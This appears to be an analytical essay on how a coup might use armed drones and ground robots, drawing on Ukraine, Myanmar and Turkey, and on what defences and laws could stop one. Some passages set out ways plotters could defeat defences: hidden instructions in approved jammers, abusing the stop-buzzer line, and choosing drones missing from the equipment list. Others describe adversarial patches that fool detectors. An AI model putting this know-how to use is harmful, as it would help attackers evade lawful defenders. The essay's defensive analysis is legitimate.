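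These surrenders matter for a coup because plotters need to detain ministers as well as kill them. An armed ground robot can evidently frighten people into coming out and lying down, but it cannot search or handcuff them, and somebody has to take charge of them before its battery runs out. A minister behind a locked door in his own capital also has more reason to wait for help than the Russians who surrendered, who were isolated, under constant attack and unlikely to get any.

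The largest known robot assault failed. In November 2026, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had sent 28 ground robots armed with grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack. He adds that the next 28 might get through, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

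Assaults remain a small part of what ground robots do. Bidochko reports that combat accounts for 2 per cent of the Third Assault Brigade's robot tasks. A co-founder of Tencore said in July 2026 that a "very small number" of its robots had combat roles, though the number was growing each month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). An army officer quoted by The Insider gives a breakdown that leaves about 28 per cent for combat and "special objectives", so definitions vary. Either way, most of the loss rates above are for robots delivering water and ammunition rather than attacking people who expected them.

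### Stairs, doors and barricades

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warns against overstating the significance of the April capture. Infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that still stop robots. Most military ground robots use wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to repair. According to the Atlantic Council, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear buildings when small groups of Russians get into a town.

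Stairs can stop a ground robot. A typical stair rises about 17 cm for every 28 cm of depth, a slope of 31 degrees. A wheel has trouble with any step as high as its radius, so a small wheeled robot may not manage even the first stair. A tracked robot can climb if its tracks are long enough to rest on at least two stair edges at once, which are 33 cm apart, but it may tip over backwards. If its centre of mass is 40 cm in front of the rearmost point of contact, it tips once that centre is more than 40/tan 31°, or about 66 cm, above the stairs. Mounting a heavy gun on top raises the centre of mass, so heavily armed robots are among the least suited to stairs.

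A robot 1.5 m long and 1 m wide needs a circle 1.8 m across to turn on the spot, so it can drive down a corridor 1.5 m wide but can't turn round in it. To get out, it must reverse past anything the defenders have put behind it since it entered.

Legs get a robot past many obstacles. Boston Dynamics rates its four-legged robot Spot for steps of up to 30 cm, and with an arm attached Spot can open ordinary doors. A locked or barricaded door is harder because Spot is light. A ground robot can't push harder than its grip allows, which is roughly its weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction between its feet and the floor. Spot weighs about 33 kg, so with a coefficient of 0.6 it can push with at most 0.6 × 33 × 9.8, or 194 newtons. Sliding 200 kg of furniture across a floor with a coefficient of 0.4 takes 784 newtons. A 300 kg tracked robot could do that easily, but it would have to climb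 the stairs first if the furniture were on the second floor.

| Type of robot | Stairs | Locked door | Furniture barricade | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | Usually stopped | Stopped unless heavy or armed | Heavy models can push through | Often stuck |
| Tracked | Some can climb, but may tip | Heavy models can break light doors | Heavy models can push through | Slow, may lose a track |
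| Four-legged | Can climb | Usually stopped | Too light to push it, may climb over | Best of the four |
| Humanoid | Can climb, but may fall | Usually stopped | Too light to push most, may take it apart | May fall |

Humanoid robots are improving quickly. In Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April 2025, only six of 21 starters finished, and the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, with three battery changes. A year later the winning robot finished in about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. But neither race included stairs or locked doors, and nobody tried to stop the robots. There seems to be no published test of a humanoid against a barricaded and defended building.

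Buildings also make robots harder to steer. Rivero recalls taking nearly 40 minutes to drive a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres to work it out. His team's missions failed most often because they lost contact with the robot around buildings and ditches. Better software will solve part of this problem, but most ground robots still need a person to drive them in 2026, according to RAND's commentary. In the ruins of Vovchansk, near the Russian border, reporters watched a robot evacuation that took nearly 12 hours (Ukrinform, *Evacuation Under Fire*).

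Plotters can get through any of these obstacles if they are willing to destroy the building. The attack in the Kharkiv region began with a robot blowing up the entrance, and in January 2026 the Third Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines into an attack on troops sheltering in a building. A barricade cannot withstand that. But plotters who want to broadcast from the television station, or to show the prime minister in custody, would lose much of what they came for if they blew up the building. A barricade forces them to choose between destroying it and being delayed, and delay helps the side still legally in office.

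### What happens when people attack robots

In March 2024, Massachusetts State Police sent a Spot robot named Roscoe and two wheeled or tracked bomb-disposal robots into a house in Barnstable where a man with a rifle had barricaded himself. Roscoe checked the main floors and found the man in the basement. The man knocked Roscoe over twice, then shot it three times, which cut off its communications. He also fired at one of the other robots. The police eventually used tear gas and arrested him, and nobody was seriously hurt.

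This is the clearest case of a person stopping a legged robot with an ordinary firearm, and it took only three bullets. But the police still got what they wanted from Roscoe, which was to learn where the man was without risking an officer. Plotters could send in a cheap robot first for the same purpose, and guards who shot it would reveal their position to whatever followed.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis without damaging them. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of a Waymo taxi and set it on fire. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more, and Waymo temporarily stopped serving the area. People have also kicked, stolen and vandalised delivery robots, which are smaller and slower. When two people tried to steal one in Los Angeles in 2023, its operator gave the police the robot's video, which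 helped to convict them.

All these machines were easy to stop because their makers designed them to be harmless. A driverless taxi brakes for anyone who steps in front of it, and a delivery robot waits for people to move. Neither can defend itself, and the owners would rather lose a machine than injure somebody. The withdrawal in Los Angeles was also a commercial decision. Waymo could afford to lose a few cars, but it gained nothing by sending more into a riot. Plotters whose lives depended on the next few hours would have a strong reason to keep sending machines despite the losses.

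The attacks show that crowds are willing to destroy machines, sometimes without much provocation, and rarely with the hesitation they might feel before attacking a person. It is unclear whether they would attack a machine that could shoot back, and there appears to be no recorded case of an unarmed crowd disabling an armed robot.

### An armed robot with drones overhead

People have to get within a few metres of a taxi to burn it. Nobody could safely get that close to the robot at the Ukrainian crossroads, because drones spotted anyone who approached and the operator opened fire with a weapon that can kill at more than a kilometre. The robot's cameras would also record everyone who tried, as the Los Angeles delivery robot's did, and the new government might review the video.

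A machine gun protects a ground robot from people much better than from drones. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands robots in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, wants a robot that can shoot down FPV drones on the move and calls it a possible "game changer", according to Rozouvan (2026), in *DDAC 2026*. Until armies have many such robots, FPV drones will be the most reliable way to stop an armed ground robot. A government that wanted to use them in its own capital would need to keep trained pilots on duty and leave gaps in the nets it had hung over its streets.

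Guards without FPVs have a better chance indoors, where the plotters' camera drones cannot follow as easily and walls limit the robot's field of fire. They can also shoot down or jam the drones first. The robot at the crossroads relied on drones to find its targets. Without drones watching a square, the robot's operator would have to find the guards through the robot's own cameras, which are close to the ground and easily blocked by parked cars and street corners.

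## What could civilians do, and what does the law allow?

Civilians in the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson have more experience of armed drones than almost any others. Russian forces hold the far bank of the Dnipro river, a few kilometres away, and have used small drones to hunt pedestrians, cyclists and buses since the summer of 2024. Residents have learned to survive mostly by staying out of sight, but that would not stop a coup. In Turkey in 2016, civilians helped to defeat one by filling the streets.

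### Living under drones in Kherson

Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. More than half of these casualties, 179 dead and 1,481 injured, were in the Kherson region. The mission later reported in *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians across the country in June 2026 than in any earlier month of the war.

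Short-range drones killed six people in Kherson and injured 132 in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UN records highest civilian casualty toll in Ukraine since 2022*. Almost 80 per cent of the city's 283,000 pre-war residents have left, a regional official says in ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026), so about 57,000 remain. On these figures, a resident had about a 1 in 400 chance of being killed or injured by these drones that month, even with nets, detectors, jammers and two years of practice. At the same rate, the risk over a year would be about 1 in 34.

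Officials disagree about what share of drones the defences in Ukraine's Kherson region stop. The governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, said that about 100,000 drones attacked the region in 2025 and that Ukrainian forces destroyed 93,000 small drones, or 97 per cent (Zabrisky, 2026, *How Kherson Became a Live Testing Ground for Drone Defence*). However, 93,000 is 93 per cent of 100,000. Another official said that up to 80 per cent were shot down or jammed (112.ua, *Drone attacks on Kherson region have increased tenfold*). Drones killed 130 civilians in the region in 2025 and injured 1,195.

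| Share of drones stopped | Drones that got through in 2025 | Drones that got through per casualty | Drones plotters must send for 10,000 to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | About 2,900 | 2 | 333,000 |
| 93% | 7,000 | 5 | 143,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 15 | 50,000 |

Even the lowest of these rates would seriously hinder plotters. But 100,000 drones in a year is about 270 a day, spread over a whole region, and a coup might bring thousands within an hour. Soldiers with jammers and guns also accounted for most of the drones stopped, so the table is weak evidence of what civilians could achieve without them.

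### What residents do for themselves

Residents can put up nets. Crews had installed 207 km of netting in the Kherson region by 2026, but the regional administration says it cannot cover the whole city quickly, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*. Korabelov.info's *In Kherson, free nets to protect against Russian drones are being distributed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the region's governor, Prokudin, offered free netting to anyone willing to hang it over a doorway, courtyard or shop. People in a capital could do the same, but they would have to do it before a coup, so they would need to believe that one was likely.

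Warnings are less dependable. Many residents carry a small drone detector, according to United24 Media's *Kherson Becomes Russia’s Drone Warfare Training Ground Targeting Civilians, FT Reports*. One popular model, the Tsukorok, vibrates, sounds an alarm and shows the type of drone, Espreso reports. But like other radio detectors, it misses fibre-optic drones, which are increasingly common in Kherson.

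People are then left to rely on hearing the drone. Serhiy Ivashchenko, who heads the riverside suburb of Antonivka, says in the Kyiv Independent's *'Killzone'* that people can hear an FPV drone when it is 50 to 100 m away. At 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in two to four seconds. After drones wounded him twice in 2024, Ivashchenko bought a detector and a shotgun, and he says the gun saved his life in a third attack. When the reporter asked whether civilians were allowed to carry firearms for self-defence, he replied that any means of saving lives was good.

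Most of the other precautions are ways to avoid being seen. *A 'human safari'* (Tokariuk, 2025) reports that people shelter under trees and stay indoors on clear days. Some told the UN mission that they drove only in cloud, fog or darkness, while others had stopped travelling by car. *Hunted From Above* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports that drones attacked shops and delivery vehicles until nearly all the shops in the worst-hit areas closed, and that buses stopped serving much of Antonivka. The suburb had 4,570 residents in May 2024, 2,300 that December and fewer than 900 by late 2025.

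Drones could stop crowds from resisting a robot-heavy seizure of power. *Killzone* (Poberezhnyi, Harary and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kherson was suffering 600 to 700 drone attacks a week in March 2025. Plotters with 10,000 drones could launch that many attacks in an hour, and they would need to keep people indoors for only a day or two. People in a capital would also have had no time to learn what an FPV drone sounds like or which streets have cover.

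However, drones have not captured Kherson. After more than two years of attacks, the city still has a Ukrainian administration, police and ambulances. The river and the Ukrainian army are much of the reason. Still, drones can empty a street, but they have evidently not made the city's officials give up.

It is hard to tell whether residents are becoming safer. Casualties from all weapons in the Kherson region fell to six killed and 105 injured in October 2026, but the UN mission says in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) that a local ceasefire may partly explain the fall. Late that month, the governor said drones were striking the region up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*, 2026).

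### Myanmar's resistance and its drones

Opponents of Myanmar's 2021 coup went further and built their own drone forces, but far too late to stop it. The army detained the country's leaders before dawn on 1 February, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. Strikes and mass protests followed. Within two months the security forces had killed more than 500 people, and some protesters had left the cities to form armed groups or join existing ones.

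These groups adapted shop-bought camera drones and agricultural drones to drop small bombs on army posts. The army had aircraft and artillery but, at first, little protection against drones. In October 2023 three ethnic armed groups began an offensive in northern Shan State, bombing outposts from drones before their infantry attacked, and overran scores of positions. In August 2024 one of the groups captured Lashio, the seat of a regional army command.

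In April 2024 the shadow government that opposes the army said its forces had sent 29 drones against military headquarters and an air base in Naypyidaw, the capital. The army said it had foiled the attack and that nobody was hurt. The raid embarrassed the generals but did not weaken their control of the city.

The army then bought large numbers of Chinese drones, set up its own drone units and used more jammers. China restricted exports of drones and parts, which made it harder for the resistance to replace its losses, and pressed armed groups near its border to stop fighting. In 2025 the army regained several towns, including Lashio, which it got back through a deal China brokered. Conscription and air strikes also helped the army, so its recovery doesn't show how much the drones and jammers contributed.

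Almost none of this could happen in the first hours of a coup. Myanmar's resistance needed months to find drones, train pilots and work out tactics, and it had countryside to retreat to. It also gained most while the army was slow to adopt drones. Plotters who relied on robots would have drones and probably jammers from the start, so civilians who bought camera drones to oppose them would immediately face the kind of stronger opponent that the resistance met only later.

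### What crowds did in Turkey

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army closed the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul and sent tanks into the streets. Aircraft bombed parliament in Ankara. Shortly after midnight President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go out and resist. Mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers. Crowds surrounded and climbed onto tanks, and local authorities parked lorries and construction vehicles across the gates of barracks. By morning the soldiers on the main bridge had surrendered.

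Crowds were one of several reasons the coup failed. The plotters had to start hours early because the intelligence service had become suspicious, and they failed to capture Erdoğan. Police fought them, and senior commanders declared on television that the army as a whole was not involved. The general staff later said that 8,651 military personnel had taken part, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces.

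Even so, the crowds helped by physically blocking vehicles and making soldiers hesitate. Soldiers did shoot, and about 250 people other than the plotters died. But the plotters had dozens of tanks and thousands of rifles and could have killed many more, so most of the soldiers must have held back at least some of the time. Many were conscripts or cadets who said that officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack, so the people shouting at them were telling them something they didn't know.

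A crowd can block a ground robot, at least if the robot is unarmed or its operator is unwilling to hurt anyone. It cannot surround a drone, or persuade an autonomous machine by telling it that its commander has lied. A remote pilot might hesitate, but he is out of earshot. The UN bulletin describes a 68-year-old man near Kherson who noticed a drone following his car in October 2024 and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed, but the pilot dropped an explosive on him.

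Russian pilots attacking a foreign city in wartime are an extreme case, and pilots ordered to kill their own countrymen might refuse more often. But plotters could pick a small number of willing pilots, while the Turkish plotters depended on thousands of soldiers who had never agreed to a coup. Appeals on television and by phone might still reach the pilots if the government kept a broadcaster on the air.

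### Are people more willing to attack a machine?

Crowds would plausibly do better against robots than against soldiers. Many people would not throw a stone at a frightened 20-year-old conscript, but crowds in San Francisco and Los Angeles readily burned driverless taxis. Destroying a robot also leaves no grieving family and no dead soldier for the plotters to avenge.

In Turkey, though, sympathy for conscripts did not restrain everyone. People on the Bosphorus bridge beat surrendering soldiers, and at least two cadets died. Fear of being shot is probably the main thing that keeps people away from an armed opponent, and replacing the soldier with a machine does not reduce that fear. The change may even increase it, since people cannot plead with a machine.

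Greater willingness to act would therefore help most against robots that cannot shoot, such as supply vehicles, or that are stuck or out of ammunition. Supply vehicles are worth stopping because armed robots depend on regular supplies. Crowds could also protect a building before any robots arrived. Turkish councils moved their lorries within hours, using drivers and vehicles they already had.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States?

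American law lets civilians do very little to a drone in flight. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and deliberately destroying one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with licensed or authorised radio communications, which rules out jamming. A person who shot at a drone carrying explosives might successfully plead self-defence at trial, but the law does not give them permission in advance.

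Until recently the same laws stopped most police forces and prisons from disabling drones. Georgia's prison system recorded 71 cases of drone activity in November 2025 but could not legally use jammers, according to Prison Phone Justice's *Georgia Bristles at Federal Law that Prohibits Drone Interceptions*. Louisiana passed a law in June 2025 to let specially trained officers disable drones, but a state cannot waive federal law.

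The president signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. It gave state, local, tribal and territorial police, as well as prison staff, the power to stop a drone that poses a credible threat to people, important sites, large events or prisons. They may disrupt its control link, take it over, seize it or destroy it. They must first complete federal training, may use only technology on a federal list, and must report each use to the Justice and Homeland Security departments within 48 hours. Anyone who acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation, according to Phelps Dunbar's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power to Block Drone Risks* (2026). The power expires at the end of 2031.

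The two departments issued an interim rule on 1 July 2026 that put the Act into practice. The rule creates two certificates, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). One covers detecting drones and warning their pilots. The other covers disabling or destroying drones, and officers obtain it through the FBI's national counter-drone training centre.

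| Action | Civilian | State or local officer with the right certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a net or grille on one's own building | Lawful, subject to building rules | Lawful, subject to building rules |
| Detect a drone | Usually lawful if the device does not intercept communications | Lawful with the detection certificate |
| Jam a drone or take it over | Illegal | Lawful against a credible threat, with listed equipment |
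| Shoot down a drone | Illegal unless a defence such as self-defence applies | Lawful against a credible threat, with listed equipment |

The Act covers only uncrewed aircraft. An officer who jammed a ground robot would have no protection under it, even if the officer had the same equipment and certificate and the same plotters were controlling the robot. This gap matters less than it might seem, because blocking a ground robot with a parked lorry needs no radio licence, but Congress could easily close it.

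### The radio orders and the petitions against them

A police force also needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, before it can transmit a jamming signal. On 2 July 2026 the FCC issued four measures, summarised in its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. They allow manufacturers to import listed equipment and sell it to the police before normal approval, and give police and prisons temporary permission to transmit. The FCC also ruled that certified officers would not break section 333, and that companies may test jammers on drones they control.

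The temporary permission comes from the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026). It covers the whole country and expires after 180 days, on about 29 December 2026. The FCC does not appear to have renewed it by early December. If it lapses, the Act and the certificates will remain in force, but police will need another authorisation to jam drones.

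CTIA, the trade association of American mobile operators, challenged all four measures on 3 August. It fears that police jammers will disrupt lawful calls, and asks the FCC to begin with a closely monitored pilot programme. It wants each force to notify affected licence holders, coordinate with them or get their approval before deploying a jammer. It also wants forces to follow the "stop buzzer" rules for experimental transmitters, which require somebody to be on hand to switch the equipment off at once. Final replies were due on 29 September, and the FCC does not seem to have ruled since.

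CTIA argues that the FCC cannot exempt local police from section 333 because Congress did not do so in the Act. The FCC answers that officers working under federal supervision share the federal government's immunity. CTIA replies that this immunity belongs only to people acting as the government's agents, while the interim rule describes local forces as acting independently. If a court agreed with CTIA, officers who used the new powers could have broken the law even if they had followed every step.

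The requests about interference are much less suitable for a coup than for a football match, which the police can plan for months. Guards could not telephone every mobile operator in the capital while drones were approaching, and a plotter who knew the stop-buzzer number could ring it and claim that the jammer was endangering lives. A force could avoid some of these problems by agreeing with the operators in advance when it may jam and how it will identify a genuine request to stop.

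### Britain leaves the decision to police chiefs

British civilians face similar restrictions. Under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, anyone who uses equipment to deliberately interfere with radio communications can be jailed for up to two years. Parliament has made exceptions for prisons and the police. A 2021 law lets officers order a pilot to land a drone, and lets police get authority to interfere with one in more circumstances than before.

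That authority normally comes from a senior officer, usually the chief constable, rather than a minister. England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, each with its own chief, so a prime minister plotting a coup could not cancel the power everywhere with a single order. The drawback is that guards who need a chief constable's approval must either get it before an attack or lose time reaching the chief during one.

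### If the people who approve the equipment are the plotters

The American system depends on the federal government being on the defenders' side. It would be if the plotter were, say, the head of a robotics company, but not in Forethought's scenario of a president who turns the army's machines against the constitution. The president appoints the heads of the six federal bodies that jointly decide which equipment the police may use.

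The simplest abuse would be to withdraw the police's permission to jam. Under the FCC's order, officials may end the temporary authority without a hearing. A president with those officials on his side could make police jamming unlawful again in an afternoon, perhaps citing interference with emergency calls. Equipment that does not transmit would not need the FCC's permission, but plotters at the Justice Department could still interfere with training and certificates.

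Plotters could act more quietly by shaping the list of approved equipment. They could keep off it any system that worked well against their own machines, or approve one with a hidden instruction to ignore those machines. They might not need to tamper with anything, because the list names makes and models, and the FBI portal that carries it is open to personnel in the armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as the police. Anyone with access could look up what equipment the defenders were likely to have and choose drones that it could not stop.

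Six bodies are harder to corrupt than one, and honest technical staff might notice if a good jammer kept failing its evaluation. Police forces could also reduce their dependence on the list by buying from several manufacturers and using nets, grilles and barriers, which a hidden instruction in a jammer cannot disable.

The law has most of its effect before an attack, because it determines what equipment police forces buy and who learns to use it. Once an attack had begun, it would probably matter less, because the lawful government, if it survived, would be unlikely to prosecute an officer for jamming the drones that attacked it, and a valid certificate would not save him if the plotters won. The law would still affect guards who hesitate, because an official message cancelling their authority to jam would give them a respectable reason to do nothing.

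One remedy would be a statute giving the guards of parliaments and courts a permanent power that the executive could not suspend on its own. Under their standing orders, a sudden withdrawal of authority during an attack could be treated as a reason to check with the legislature, not to switch everything off.

### Should more people have jammers?

If the authorities might be the attackers, there is a case for letting many more people own equipment that can stop drones. Plotters will get jammers even if they are illegal, so a ban would only stop law-abiding people from having them. Ivashchenko's experience with a shotgun also shows that a private weapon can save its owner when no soldiers are nearby.

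The case against jammers is stronger. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a jammer that blocked mobile-phone frequencies within a radius of 300 m (0.28 km²) would stop about 2,800 people from calling an ambulance. Jamming satellite positioning can mislead aircraft, including medical helicopters, which is why Phelps Dunbar advises prisons to coordinate with air traffic control. Ukrainian soldiers often jam their own side's drones by mistake, and untrained civilians are unlikely to do better.

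Privately owned jammers would also cause harm every year, even if a coup never came. If a country had 10,000 of them and their owners misused 1 per cent annually, it would have 100 incidents a year. Burglars, for example, could use them to disable wireless alarms. In a coup, some owners would support the plotters, and others would jam police radios by accident. A ban also makes an unexplained loss of signal around parliament more useful as a warning, because if thousands of people owned jammers, any of them could be the cause.

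Shotguns are harder to rule out because they do not disrupt communications, and in many countries hunters and clay-target shooters already own them and have the skills that worked best in Ukrainian training. But inviting the public to shoot at drones would endanger police, ambulance and news drones and anyone beneath them. A government could instead enrol experienced shooters as police reservists and train them with the guards they would support.

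Nets, barricades and passive detectors are much less risky than jammers for civilians to own. They cannot disrupt a telephone network, and a badly hung net mostly endangers the people who walk under it. Governments could distribute these defences as freely as Kherson does. They could give jammers to many separate police forces whose officers have practised with them and do not all answer to the same minister.

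## Which defences still work against autonomous machines arriving in large numbers?

Police jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which helps only if the drone still needs a pilot. By late 2026 many attack drones could finish their flight after losing the link, although very few could do everything a pilot does. How well a government's defences work depends on how much software has taken over from the pilot and how many machines arrive at once.

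### What drones can do without a pilot

A drone may be able to navigate without satellites, home in on a target a person has chosen, choose a target itself, or coordinate with other drones. These abilities have developed at very different speeds.

Some Ukrainian drones already navigate without satellites by comparing live video of the ground with stored images of the terrain, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Snow can confuse software trained only on pictures of bare ground. Navigation would be easier for plotters, because their drones might fly only 2 km over streets that anyone can photograph beforehand.

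Many drones can home in on a target that the pilot has picked, which the Kyiv Independent compares to the tracking focus on a decent camera. According to the military blog Trench Art, homing spread widely among FPVs in 2025 and among longer-range winged drones in 2026, and largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay had described. If so, a modern fleet would lose a smaller share of sorties to enemy jamming than the 31 per cent his team lost. Russia began mass-producing its own homing drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

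Choosing targets is much harder for software. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack. A Ukrainian officer told the outlet that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. The founder of a German company, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says its software identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty.

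One report contradicts this. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because it officially has no such weapons. Even if the story is true, one test with ten drones is little evidence of how reliable they were.

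Near the front, software can treat almost anyone beyond a certain line as an enemy, but in a capital, ministers, guards, plotters and passers-by share the same streets. Recognising a person also requires a detailed image. At a distance of 100 m, a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view captures a scene 200 m across, so a person half a metre wide fills about three pixels. A drone that has to find one minister must therefore get close, but one used only to frighten people out of a square doesn't need to recognise anyone.

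Drones that coordinate need a link again, this time with each other. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drones in a swarm have to share out targets and avoid collisions. They normally do this by exchanging radio messages. If guards jam those messages and 20 drones each pick one of 20 targets at random, about seven targets will escape attack. Plotters could avoid this by assigning targets before take-off, but the remaining drones could not then take over the targets of those shot down.

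### What the 1 per cent estimate means

Bidochko reports an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most other systems that people call autonomous follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The estimate comes without a count or a definition of "truly autonomous", but it fits CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Even machines that fight without soldiers beside them usually have remote operators. In an all-robot operation near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

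Even if only a small share of drones are autonomous, there could still be many of them. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. One per cent of that is 2,000 a month, which would add up to Davidson's guess of 10,000 drones in five months. Armies keep autonomy rare partly to save money, because they don't want to put an expensive computer in something that will explode within the hour. Plotters who expected to fight for only a day could afford to spend more on each machine.

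The share is likely to grow. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that he expected wider use within 18 months. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that President Zelenskyy warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Robots in kitchens and car factories

Ground robots have improved fast too, mostly in peaceful settings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised ten tasks, then tried each one ten times in unfamiliar rooms. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Every model could reliably walk the robot to a goal. But across all the models, only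 five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots have done some similar work. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a version of GPT Astra to a humanoid that tidied a kitchen it had never been in and fetched medicine that was out of view. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movement. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96 per cent success. The company did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

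A robot that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time will still often fail at a long job. If taking over a building required 20 consecutive steps and the robot could not retry any of them, it would complete the job about 44 per cent of the time. Robots can often try again, but people defending a building may barricade doors or shoot, which a robot handling brackets does not face.

The most capable of these machines may be the easiest to disconnect. An AI model as large as GPT-6.2 Astra runs in a data centre, so a robot that depends on it needs a network connection. Anthropic found that such models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do better when they supervise a smaller controller trained to move the robot, which can run on the robot itself. If guards cut the connection, the robot might keep its balance but receive no further instructions from the large model.

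Drones face a similar limit. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, writes that most drones send their images to a ground station for analysis. He calculates that a drone carrying a data-centre chip and a spare battery, which together weigh about 1.5 kg, could run the chip for only ten seconds. That seems far too low, because a 300 g lithium battery could run a 350-watt chip for several minutes. The weight is a better objection, since an entire FPV drone may weigh only 2 kg. Developers shrink the software to fit on a small, cheap computer, which makes it less capable.

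### Which defences depend on a link

| Defence | What it needs from the machine | Against a machine that steers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link, or taking it over | A radio link to a person or data centre | Fails, though jamming may still disrupt radio between drones |
| Finding the pilot by radio | A pilot who transmits | Fails |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite positioning | Reliance on satellites | Fails if the machine navigates by camera |
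| Smoke, screens and deceptive patterns | Reliance on cameras | Can work, with no pilot to correct the error |
| Shotguns and interceptor drones | Being within reach | Work, but radio detectors may give no warning |
| Nets and grilles | Having to pass through the opening | Work |
| Bollards, locked doors and stairs | Having to travel on the ground | Work as well as before |

Nets could be more effective against autonomous drones than against piloted ones, including the fibre-optic drones that had already made jamming unreliable. A pilot who sees a net looks for a way round it, whereas software may not detect the thin cord, or may keep steering towards the minister behind the net. Plotters could reduce this advantage by training their machines on pictures of nets.

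Guns still work against autonomous drones that fly without a radio link, but radio detectors would miss these drones, as they miss fibre-optic ones. The shooters would therefore need radar, microphones or lookouts to find them.

### Can guards deceive a machine's cameras?

A machine that uses a camera to choose or follow a target can make mistakes that a person would not. For example, a computed pattern, often called an adversarial patch, can stop image-recognition software from detecting the object it covers. Most of the evidence comes from pasting patterns into digital pictures. Printing a pattern and filming it outdoors is a much harder test, because the printer changes the colours and the camera blurs fine detail.

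In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patterns designed to hide cars from detection software, both on a computer and outdoors. On the computer, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the software's confidence that it was looking at a car by 86 per cent. Outdoors, a printed sheet on the roof worked better than the strips and cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, so the digital test was a poor guide to the best layout. The researchers also knew exactly which software they were attacking, YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

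Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had less success. They limited their patterns to colours their printer could produce and to sheets that would fit on a vehicle. One pattern worked about 12 per cent of the time in simulation. They found no effect when they tested a printed copy, although the test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13 per cent. They also compared each pattern with another object of the same size, and found that most of the apparent effect on object detectors came from having anything on the roof at all, so guards who can't design such patterns may get much of the same effect from a plain tarpaulin.

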